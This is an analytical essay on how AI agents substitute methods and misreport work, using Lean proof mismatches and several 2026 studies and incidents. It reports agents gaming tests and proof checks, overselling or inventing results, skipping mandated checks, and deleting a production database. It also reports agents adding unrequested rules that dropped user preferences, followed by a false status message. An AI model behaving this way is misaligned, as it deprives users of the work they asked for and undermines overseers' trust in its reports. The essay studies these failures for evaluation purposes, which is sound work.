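The Lean proof divides in the same way but gets its bound on the waves from an auxiliary theorem, which uses four derivatives to obtain a finite sum of terms of order 1/|k|⁴. To compensate for the division, the proof applies that theorem at order m + 1, so it needs (m + 1) + 4 = m + 5 derivatives. The paper's estimate implies the Lean estimate, but not conversely. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several other Lean theorems.

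The wave argument looks sound, so the mismatch gives no reason to think that Lemma 8.6 is false. But Lean has not checked the estimate as printed. Anyone relying on the Lean version would have to check that the weaker estimate is enough in each place where the paper uses the lemma.

In the second mismatch the argument itself changes. Lemma 10.5 shows that two solutions of a particular flow problem must coincide. It calls the difference between their velocities w and the difference between their pressures π, and aims to prove that w = 0. Part of the proof limits the pressure's contribution near the edge of a ball of radius R, written as the integral of π w·∇χ_R, where χ_R is a function that equals 1 inside the ball and falls smoothly to 0 outside it. The two bounds on the size of this integral are:

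- in the paper, (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)];
- in Lean, C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

Here B measures the size of w around the ball, A measures how steeply w varies there, and C is a constant independent of R. The last term is the same in both bounds, since R^(−3/4)/R = R^(−7/4). The rest differs, and only the Lean bound involves A.

The extra quantity appears because the Lean proof handles the pressure differently. The pressure depends on the velocity through Riesz transforms, operators that rescale each wave in a function according to its direction. The paper measures the relevant function by an average of its 3/2 power and cites a known theorem that the transforms increase this average by at most a constant factor. The Lean proof moves the transforms onto another part of the integral and applies the Sobolev inequality, which limits a function's size by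 the size of its derivative. It then only has to bound the transforms for averages of squares, which is easy. The derivative in the Sobolev inequality introduces A.

A likely reason for the change is that the route through squares took less work. A paper can cite a hard theorem in one line, but a Lean proof has to contain or import a proof of it. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds for every moment in the time interval and the paper's holds for almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two are hard to compare.

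They also gave both passages to GPT-6 Astra Ultra, which described each discrepancy after about three minutes. In their prompts, they named the passage and said they suspected a mistranslation, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole paper. They also compared the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy. They think the companion proof for the Euler equations very likely has similar problems, but they have made only preliminary checks of it.

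### What the mismatches imply

They do not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, because neither affects its statement and the Lean proof is complete without the paper's versions of the two estimates. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem, and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026) reports that Hansen repeated this to the press and added that both proofs may well be valid. The phrase "proof error" in that headline is misleading, because nobody has shown an error in either proof.

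The paper's further claim, that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct, is too strong when the written proof is long. If Lean proves the theorem, the written proof's conclusion is at least true, and so is any lemma in it that has a faithful Lean counterpart. The two examples do show that a reader can't assume such a counterpart exists without looking for it.

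The Lean check had strongly influenced how people received the result. Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. The paper itself, at 166 dense pages, was little help. Two weeks before Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen published their comparison, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could teach much, although mathematicians believed it to be technically correct. Some of this belief presumably rested on the Lean check, which supports the theorem much better than it supports the proof in the paper. In Reed's report, Circelli said, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

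OpenAI's response is public only through journalists' reports. Deutschlandfunk Nova says the company confirmed the discrepancy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, from early November, reports OpenAI's view that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The same article calls the problem "unlikely to be fatal" and says Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and would leave the theorem proved. It would also mean that where the two proofs differ, the written one has not been checked by machine and needs ordinary refereeing.

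That refereeing was still under way in October. The Clay Institute had given no verdict when TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* appeared in September. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. A separate dispute, which even a perfectly faithful formalisation would not settle, is whether the theorem answers the question that mathematicians most wanted answered. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

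### Whether faithful translation is possible in general

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, which they summarise as "harder than any computational problem". The summary is easy to misread, so each premise needs separate explanation.

The argument begins with an imaginary textbook. Its author takes the e-th polynomial pₑ from a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial if r exists, which requires nₑ to exist.

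A formal proof does not always follow the argument it was given. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. A translator can still produce Lean code that compiles, because `sInf`, Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then has nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the number described in the text does not exist.

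The first premise is that a faithful translation preserves presuppositions, so a text about a nonexistent number has no faithful translation. The second is that a trustworthy translator always answers with either a faithful translation or the verdict "this cannot be translated". Together they imply that the translator's answers show, for every e, whether nₑ exists.

The third premise is that no algorithm can determine this for every e. It rests on the theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. That theorem implies that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation in at most nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. For such a polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

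Whether a program halts on every input is harder to determine than whether it halts on one given input. Someone with an oracle that always answers the second question correctly could check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one. But if the program halts on every input, the search never ends. The paper proves that no other way of using the oracle works either. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" give further levels of still harder problems, and there is no highest level. In the summary, "any computational problem" means any problem on one of these levels.

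The mathematics is undisputed, but it has less bearing on practice than the summary suggests. It concerns a translator that must succeed on every polynomial in an infinite list, whereas an ordinary textbook that defines "the smallest n such that" normally gives a reason why one exists. A reviewer can require that reason, for instance by rejecting any use of `sInf` without a proof that the set is nonempty. This avoids the problem in the same way as the restricted rules for sorting functions.

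The second premise is also optional. A checker may answer "undecided", which Eigner and colleagues accept as a valid verdict in an audit procedure based on the paper. The theorem does not rule out a translator that is never wrong but sometimes declines to answer. It implies only that such a translator must decline on infinitely many texts, because otherwise someone could fill in the finitely many missing answers by hand and obtain the impossible algorithm. The theorem does not address how often a cautious translator declines on the texts that people actually give it, which is what matters in practice.

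It also doesn't explain the mismatches in the same paper. The impossible cases concern statement fidelity, specifically whether a named object exists. The trace proof and the pressure bound have no such ambiguity. In both, the written argument was clear enough for a careful reader to see that the Lean proof used a different argument.

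## How agents substitute another method, and how often

A run counts as a method substitution regardless of the agent's intention. The chatbot that proved the trace theorem without diagonalising may have ignored the instruction, lost track of it or judged the step unnecessary, but its proof is a substitution in each case.

### What does and does not count

An ordinary bug is a mistake in an attempt at the specified method. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods from the original papers. One of them, GraphSAGE, classifies the nodes of a network and should also work on nodes that were absent during training. The agent confused this setting with the easier one in which every node is present from the start, so its run could not test the GraphSAGE paper's claim. If the rest of the program implements GraphSAGE, correcting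 the setting fixes it. When an agent substitutes another method, someone has to remove that method and write the specified one.

An apparent substitution may also be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. In the same study, the instructions for reproducing DPR, a method for finding relevant passages of text, call for a "reduced-scale" version with fewer epochs (passes through the training data) but don't specify how many fewer. An agent that trains for a third of the original epochs has complied, though the same program would be a substitution if the instructions had required the paper's training schedule.

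An agent that discloses a substitution has still departed from its instructions, but the user can then reject the change. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing order to anonymise all user records. One agent, running Grok Code Fast 1, wrote code that exported the raw records and told the user that it did so "without anonymization". This is a serious breach, but a user who reads the message can stop it.

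An agent cheats when it makes a check pass without doing the work the check is meant to measure. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the development of *Vero*, a benchmark in which agents write Lean programs and prove them correct. The task was to write a function that returns the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph, and to prove that no path is shorter. Lean allows a definition that amounts to "the smallest path length, if there is one", without a way to compute it. The submission defined the function this way, which made the proof immediate, and used a Lean attribute to make the compiled program run a real shortest-path algorithm instead. Its outputs matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof was about a definition that never runs. Using a slow algorithm with a genuine proof would not be cheating, but it would be a substitution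 if the user had asked for a faster algorithm by name.

### When an easier algorithm is available

Vero is a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories that Ye and colleagues translated from real software projects. For each repository, the agent must prove a list of specifications, which are statements about what the functions return. In proof-only mode, the benchmark supplies a reference program and the agent proves it correct. In code-and-proof mode, the agent also writes the program and may use any algorithm that meets the specifications. Four configurations (GPT-5.5 at medium and very high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 5) attempted every repository in both modes, with 90 minutes per attempt.

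One repository solves the assignment problem. Given the price that each of n workers would charge for each of n jobs, the program must give each worker a different job at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows roughly as n³. Claude Opus 4.8 and both versions of GPT-5.5 instead wrote programs that try every assignment and keep the cheapest. There are n! assignments, which is 3,628,800 for 10 workers and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. At a billion assignments a second, trying them all for 20 workers would take about 77 years.

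The slow, exhaustive program is much easier to prove correct. The specification requires that no assignment cost less than the one returned, and after each comparison the program holds the lowest-cost assignment so far, so the proof is a simple induction over the list of assignments. The Hungarian algorithm skips most assignments, so its proof needs an invariant that links the algorithm's internal bookkeeping to the best possible cost at every step. The reference version is a 409-line state machine with six states. In proof-only mode, every configuration proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications, and the other seven concerned optimality and related bounds. The three agents that wrote the exhaustive program proved all 19.

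Ye and colleagues found at least five replacements of this kind. In the two outside the assignment problem, the agents called Lean's library merge sort, once to implement a merge sort function and once to merge lists. The specification for the sorting task forbids the first of these, a wrapper around the library function. Across the five cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications for their replacement programs, compared with 201 for the reference programs. The difference of 49 comes from the assignment problem (21) and list merging (28). For the merge sort function, GPT-5.5 at very high effort also proved all 84 specifications about the reference program, so it did not need the library call to finish.

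In a sixth case, a library of sorted collections, the same agent replaced binary search with a scan from the start of the list and proved 49 specifications instead of 24. In a list of a million items, binary search needs about 20 comparisons and the scan may need a million. The specifications don't limit running time, so both programs satisfy them.

Code-and-proof mode leaves the choice of algorithm to the agent, so none of these agents disobeyed an instruction. Comparing the modes still shows that the choice of algorithm can determine whether an agent finishes the proof, and that agents free to choose sometimes deliver a program too slow to use. It is unknown whether they would do the same if explicitly told to use a different algorithm.

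The agents' motive is also uncertain. They generally settled on a program early and did not revisit it when a proof got stuck. In one repository, Claude Opus 4.8 left 16 files of attempts to prove that its own helper function agreed with the reference definition. Rewriting the helper to match that definition would have made the proof trivial, and an agent that always looked for the easiest route would have noticed this.

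### When the original experiment is too expensive

The agent in *Beyond Execution* did have a method to follow. Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph, a workflow that guides an agent through reproducing a paper and then audits the result. It begins with a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, expected results and baselines (older methods used for comparison). The contract also lists the components the code must contain and the computing time available. The agent then looks for the data and any published code, plans the program, tries it on five to ten samples, runs the full experiment and writes a report.

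The contract also limits how the agent may repair a failed run. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time and combine the results before each model update, which leaves the training procedure essentially unchanged. It may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, because that would change the experiment.

Three checks follow the run. A program compares the results file with the contract, Claude reviews the report against the paper's claims, and another program searches the code for the required components. Yu and colleagues report a "robust execution rate" of 93% but classify only 13 of the 30 runs as free of shortcuts. The other 17 have one or more of these failures:

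| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent left out datasets, conditions or comparisons | 16 |
| The agent changed the training or evaluation procedure without authorisation | 6 |
| A core part of the method or of its comparison was missing, replaced or ineffective | 5 |
| The reduced scale or changed procedure reversed the paper's conclusion | 4 |
| The results file used the wrong names | 2 |

Substituting another method can reverse a paper's result. PEGASUS, a method for summarising text, depends on an extensively pretrained model, which the agent failed to download. It instead trained a new model from scratch for three epochs on 50,000 examples. That model scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, whereas the paper ranks PEGASUS first. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the paper was wrong. The agent also trained Vision Transformer, an image model, from scratch, which lowered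 its accuracy by 20 percentage points and put it behind the conventional networks it was supposed to outperform.

The 11 runs in the second and third rows of the table come closest to method substitution, but the agent clearly followed a different procedure in only four of them. PEGASUS and Vision Transformer are two of the four. In the other two, the agent trained ColBERT, a search method, without the difficult counterexamples it relies on, and trained BERT on tasks the agent chose itself instead of those in the paper. In other runs, the agent never ran the comparison method, the training became unstable, or a setting was wrong, as with GraphSAGE.

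Yu and colleagues also report that agents replaced failed learned components with lookups or with oracle functions, which already contain the answer, but their evidence is thin. Their example is RAG, a method in which a language model answers questions using passages it retrieves. In their summary of failure types, they write that the language model failed to compile and the agent substituted a search for exactly matching text. In their detailed account of the same experiment, they write that the language model answered from memory when retrieval failed, and got 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. These are different failures, and only the summary describes a substitution by the agent.

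The labels are also less reliable than they appear from the counts. A program assigns them by searching the verification results for phrases such as "substituted", "oracle" and "from scratch". A phrase search cannot determine whether the agent disclosed a change or whether the contract allowed it, and the DPR contract explicitly allows a smaller scale. The check for required components is similarly weak. It is formally described as a comparison of the whole program's structure with that of the original method, but the published procedure only searches one file for each component, and a component can be in that file without affecting the result.

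Yu and colleagues blame limited computing resources for many of the failures. This is plausible, since the DPR contract provides a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory for at most 18 hours. But they did not repeat the runs on better hardware, so they have not measured the effect of the limit.

They removed the checks one at a time by deleting the corresponding instructions from the agent's prompts. The average quality score was 44.2 with all the checks in place. It fell by 5.5 points without the review of the report, by 1.6 without the instructions on code structure, and by 0.7 without the numerical targets. The score combines several qualities, including reliability and completeness, so these figures do not show how many substitutions each check prevented.

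### When the agent can run the tests

Ma and colleagues tested a possible cause by varying only the instructions and tools that agents received with a task. In all 18 runs, the agents were asked to build the same reusable data-table library. In six runs, they had no access to the tests and were told to check their own work. In another six, they could run a command that listed each test by name as passed or failed, and were told to use it "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, they had the same command without that warning, and were told to stop once the tests passed and "you've covered what the task requires".

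For their library audit, Ma and colleagues read the table's code for selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and recorded whether the demonstration page called the library for each function or used its own code.

They confirmed the cases where the library was unused with the no-op ablation, which replaces library functions with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the page's own copy was doing the resizing. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run that also had a perfect score, which shows that the ablation can detect when a library is in use.

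This table gives the number of runs in which the page bypassed the library for at least one of the four functions:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Scores out of 222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 148–189 |
| Access, with the warning | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 161–222 |
| Access, without the warning | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 221–222 |

If access made no difference, all seven of these runs would fall among the 12 with access only about 2.5% of the time. But the tests operate a demonstration page, which the agents without access did not build. Ma and colleagues wrote a page to score each of those agents' libraries, and their pages called the library, so no run without access could have produced a page with its own copy of the sorting code. Those libraries could still have lacked a function entirely, but none did. The experiment supports the conclusion that agents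 put the behaviour where the tests would find it, but it cannot separate the effect of access to the tests from the effect of having to build a page for them.

The agents' recorded plans also suggest this. One GPT-5.5 run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the software that runs the tests. Another had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a library that its author could reuse, with a score of 161. Even the four Claude runs that had access to the tests and kept the library in use omitted the file needed to publish it and wrote no tests of their own. All three Claude runs without access included both.

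Libraries built without access to the tests failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 tests, so withholding them is not an obvious remedy. The effect of the warning is also unclear, because Ma and colleagues changed several other parts of the instructions at the same time. The page bypassed the library in two of six runs with the warning and five of six without it.

A common explanation for this behaviour is that training rewards agents for passing tests. This is plausible because, as the Qwen Team observed, training tests usually examine only the final files. But Ma and colleagues did not vary the training, and they leave open whether it causes the behaviour.

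### When an instruction conflicts with other values

Saebo and colleagues studied instructions that an agent might have reasons to resist. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In each run, the agent received 12 programming requests in random order, under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In a payment service, for example, the agent was instructed to save time by relying on login details the system had already checked instead of checking the user's token again. A reversed version required the second check. Both versions are close to a specified method, because each requires one of two ways to write the same function.

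The other two conflicts were whether to write test passwords into the code and whether to send user records raw or anonymised. In half of the runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach. The experiment had ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and comments, for a total of 360 runs and 4,320 requests. A program searched the new code for patterns that showed whether the agent had complied.

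The clearest drift came from GPT-5 mini in the payment service. When told to skip the second check in the presence of comments favoring security, it broke the instruction increasingly often, and at the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the instruction, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs. When told to send raw records, GPT-5 mini always complied if the comments were absent but almost never did if they were present.

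GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon an instruction in favour of security or privacy than to abandon security or privacy for something else. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes sent raw records despite an instruction to anonymise them, after reading comments that anonymisation would reduce accuracy.

Saebo and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the comments, so the effect they measured is causal. Their explanation for the asymmetry, that models hold some values more strongly than others, is a further inference. A comment about fines and legal action may be more persuasive than one about lost accuracy, whatever the model's values. They acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited, and they tested only conflicts involving security or privacy, which a request for a particular sorting algorithm seldom raises.

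The effect of long runs is harder to establish. Violations tended to increase over the 12 requests, and the order was random, so the later requests were not harder on average. But by then the agent had also read more of the hostile comments. There is some evidence that length alone has an effect. When the instruction was to write passwords into the code, violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increased even without the comments. Saebo and colleagues used a second model to look for deliberate violations, and it did not confirm that these were intentional, so the agents may just have lost track of the instruction.

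### Why there is no single rate

The four studies counted different events under different instructions:

| Study | What the instructions fixed | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The program's behaviour, with a free choice of algorithm | Complete solutions that replaced the reference algorithm | At least 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | A published experiment, on limited hardware | Reproductions in the two categories closest to method substitution | 11 of 30 |
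| Ma and colleagues | A reusable library | Runs with access to the tests in which the page bypassed the library | 7 of 12 |
| Saebo and colleagues | One of two coding practices | Requests in which the agent broke the instruction | 0–100%, depending on the model, the conflict and the stage of the run |

These counts can't be meaningfully added together because they measure different things: solutions, papers, runs and single requests. Some are departures from an instruction, while Vero's are free choices of algorithm. Ye and colleagues looked mainly at complete solutions that the same agent had not matched in proof-only mode, so their five cases are a minimum, with no clear denominator.

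The rates also depend on experimental design. Ma and colleagues' result is 7 of 12 for the runs with access to the tests but 7 of 18 for the whole experiment, so the overall rate changes with the mix of conditions. Saebo and colleagues wrote their comments to provoke violations, so their highest rates are weak evidence about codebases without such comments.

Estimating how often agents substitute another method in everyday work would require sampling real requests that name a method and checking each delivery against a written specification. None of the four studies did this. A team could do it for its own requests, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If 20 randomly chosen deliveries contained no substitution, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

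## What an agent's own report can establish

Someone who asks an agent for a bottom-up merge sort will usually learn which method it used from its closing message. The message takes seconds to read and the code may take an hour, so the message is often the only evidence of the method that anyone looks at.

Relying on an agent's own report assumes that the agent has a record of what it did, describes that record correctly, doesn't slant the description towards what the user hopes to hear, and includes everything that matters for the method. If all four assumptions hold, the sentence "I implemented bottom-up merge sort without library calls" is good evidence that the agent did so. Each can fail, and the reasons differ.

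### What the agent has a record of

When the model writes its closing message, its prompt normally still contains the code it wrote and the results of its tests. But in a long task, the program that runs the agent may replace older parts of the prompt with a summary to save space. An agent that delegates work to helper agents may also receive only their closing messages, so what it tells the user about their work is secondhand.

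The prompt also contains no record of the computation inside the model, so the model's description of that computation can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined two parallel calculations to get 95. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it incorrectly described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

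This is less damaging for a coding agent than it may seem, because method adherence mostly depends on the text of the artefact, which the model can reread before answering. It can check whether a file contains a merge loop, but it cannot reread the computation that led it to call a library sort. The exception is a method the model carries out itself, such as classifying 200 survey answers by applying a list of rules in a fixed order. The computation inside the model is then part of the method, and the agent's claim to have applied the rules in order is no better supported than Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

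### How often agents oversell their work

Agents often misdescribe even what is in their record. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. The study counts a session as "overselling" if a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better verified than the trace supports. The agent must have had access to the accurate information, but it need not have intended to mislead.

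Claude Opus 5 made these decisions as a model judge, meaning a language model used to decide whether work meets a criterion. It listed the agent's claims, looked for evidence about each in the trace, and flagged a claim if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. Admitting uncertainty excused a claim only if the agent named the specific gap. For example, an agent that admitted it could not test the page in a browser was still overselling if it also claimed that tests had passed when they had not been run.

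Another model, Claude Fable, drafted the judge's instructions from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code in production. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to uphold it, and they used the disagreements to revise the instructions further.

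| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 34.7% counts sessions with at least one misleading claim, even if the claim concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later, so it doesn't mean that a third of closing messages are false. The researchers concentrated their checks on the severe cases and give no error rate for the judge, so the 1.8% is the better-tested figure. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The sixfold difference between the two sets is a good reason not to treat either rate as general.

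In one of several sessions that involved a specified method, the user started a planning procedure that required the agent to interview them and record their answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved the file and presented a summary of a dozen decisions, although its record contained all 16 empty answers. The user noticed because they knew nobody had asked them anything, but a user who receives the wrong sorting algorithm has no such clue.

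In another session, the user explicitly invoked a delivery procedure. The agent acknowledged this in its reasoning, then continued, "This is a small, well-defined fix that doesn't need the full workflow machinery." In a third, an agent instructed to coordinate and not to implement saw a helper agent fail, made the changes itself and marked the work successful. Transluce discusses both under "monitor evasion", which means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work. The judge found this in 14.7% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions.

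Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead searched 20,574 sessions for moments when developers corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes and broken an explicit constraint in 38.33%. Two reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of 200 episodes. The rate of episodes declined over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

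By design, these counts leave out every false report that the developer believed, including any successful silent substitution. The study also can't independently confirm Transluce's, because 5,785 of its sessions come from SWE-chat.

Neither study proves that agents err more often in their own favour. Transluce counted only reports that were too favourable, so its table would omit an agent that wrongly called its own work broken. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) suggests that they do, giving a first-hand account of agents overselling their work. Its author says he often gives agents long, unsupervised tasks that are hard to check, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible. Method adherence is also harder to check than a test result, so overselling may be more common in reports about method than in ordinary sessions.

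### What a true report can leave out

If a user asks for a bottom-up merge sort and the agent writes a top-down one, the agent can truthfully report "I implemented merge sort and all the tests pass" without mentioning the change. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false claims, because the judge has to search the whole session for something missing. The published rates therefore probably leave out many of the reports that matter most for method adherence.

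A ten-line message about 2,000 lines of changes cannot cover everything, and an agent that treats the choice of algorithm as a detail will leave it out. The user can prevent that omission by asking the agent in advance for a statement about each part of the specification.

### Summaries, answers, confessions and visible reasoning

The summary an agent writes at the end of its work can be candid. At that point the agent has most of its record available, and nobody has yet accused it of anything. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four models were given a simple sorting task under 24 kinds of pressure. When the task was impossible, the models often tampered with the evaluation, even where the prompt forbade it, but they also often acknowledged doing so.

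When an agent is asked about its work later, the model writes a new answer from the question and whatever record it still has. Asking "Which lines merge the blocks?" sends the model back to the file, but asking "Why did you use recursion?" invites an explanation even if the program has no recursion. In a new session, the model may have only the files, and it then answers by reviewing the code without any memory of writing it.

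An accusatory question presupposes even more. Landes's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted a car-rental company's production database in nine seconds and then wrote a detailed confession. The missing data was enough to establish the deletion without the confession. Any statement in the confession about what the agent was thinking would be the same kind of report as Haiku's account of addition.

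Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts or answers, can be an incomplete record of its thinking. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

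These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The reasoning then almost always showed the model using the hint. Reasoning text is therefore more trustworthy about long calculations than about small influences on a choice. An agent could decide to call the built-in sort without writing out any reasoning, but it would struggle to plan a 400-line state machine that way.

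If the agent's reasoning contains a plan to skip the specified method, as it did in the delivery-procedure session, that is strong evidence that the agent skipped it, and the plan shows where to look in the files. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the agent followed the method.

### The dispute over Claude in November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the best-documented complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He claimed Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He then posted four redacted exhibits and a timeline that his engineer had compiled from Claude's logs,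 the company's Slack messages and the code history.

| Date | Events according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference that members list about looks, including skin tone. |
| 20 October | The machine-learning lead says to keep every preference unless it hurts accuracy, and Claude agrees. Within two hours, one helper agent shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another adds skin tone. |
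| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences will stay. Its review agent says a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them. Claude reports that it has fixed "two real problems". |
| 19 November | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in. Eleven minutes later, it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences about looks. |
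| 20 November | A different agent applies the rule to a new task. |

If the timeline is accurate, the agents departed from an explicit instruction, and the message of 19 November was false. It is less clear whether they did so silently. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that on 22 October Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences". The summary submitted with the code also mentioned this in one line. Kozloski replied that no human had read all the code, at a company that ships about a million lines a week. Both points can be true, because Claude apparently disclosed the change in one message and denied it in another. It is therefore more useful to ask what each message disclosed to its recipient than to label the whole episode "silent" or "disclosed".

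Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team as answering that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed the behaviour to overcaution, saying Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Soha's Vietnamese-language report *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, he added that Anthropic had deliberately limited some AI research abilities in Fable 5.2. He said overcaution also occurs in models without that change, such as Opus 5.5, and in Anthropic's own work.

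His explanation fits Keeper's timeline, in which one agent makes a rule and others treat it as given. The code change that Kozloski posted also lists Opus 5.5 as its co-author. But one company's account is weak evidence for a general cause.

Many developers were unwilling to take Anthropic's word because of an episode in June. The company had launched Fable 5 with safeguards against some kinds of AI development work, and had written in the model's documentation that these "will not be visible to the user". The safeguards could alter the prompt or the model's internal activity, and Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. The company reversed course after researchers objected (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic called invisible safeguards "the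 wrong tradeoff" and promised that users would see every intervention.

If a provider uses a safeguard of this kind to change the model's internal activity, the agent's record may not show it, so even a sincere denial from the agent would not be evidence against interference. However, the June safeguards concerned areas such as the infrastructure for training large models, and Keeper's complaint is about a rule that its agents wrote down.

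Much of the other evidence came from asking a model. Kozloski had told Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Another user pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," though it added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, because a chatbot nearly always apologises after a bad session, even if it made the right choice. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, and Soha summarise his argument.

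If Claude apologises in 95 of 100 accusations whether or not it has done anything wrong, its apology doesn't change the probability that it did. Asking another model to look for sabotage has a similar weakness, because that model may describe any unwanted rule as sabotage.

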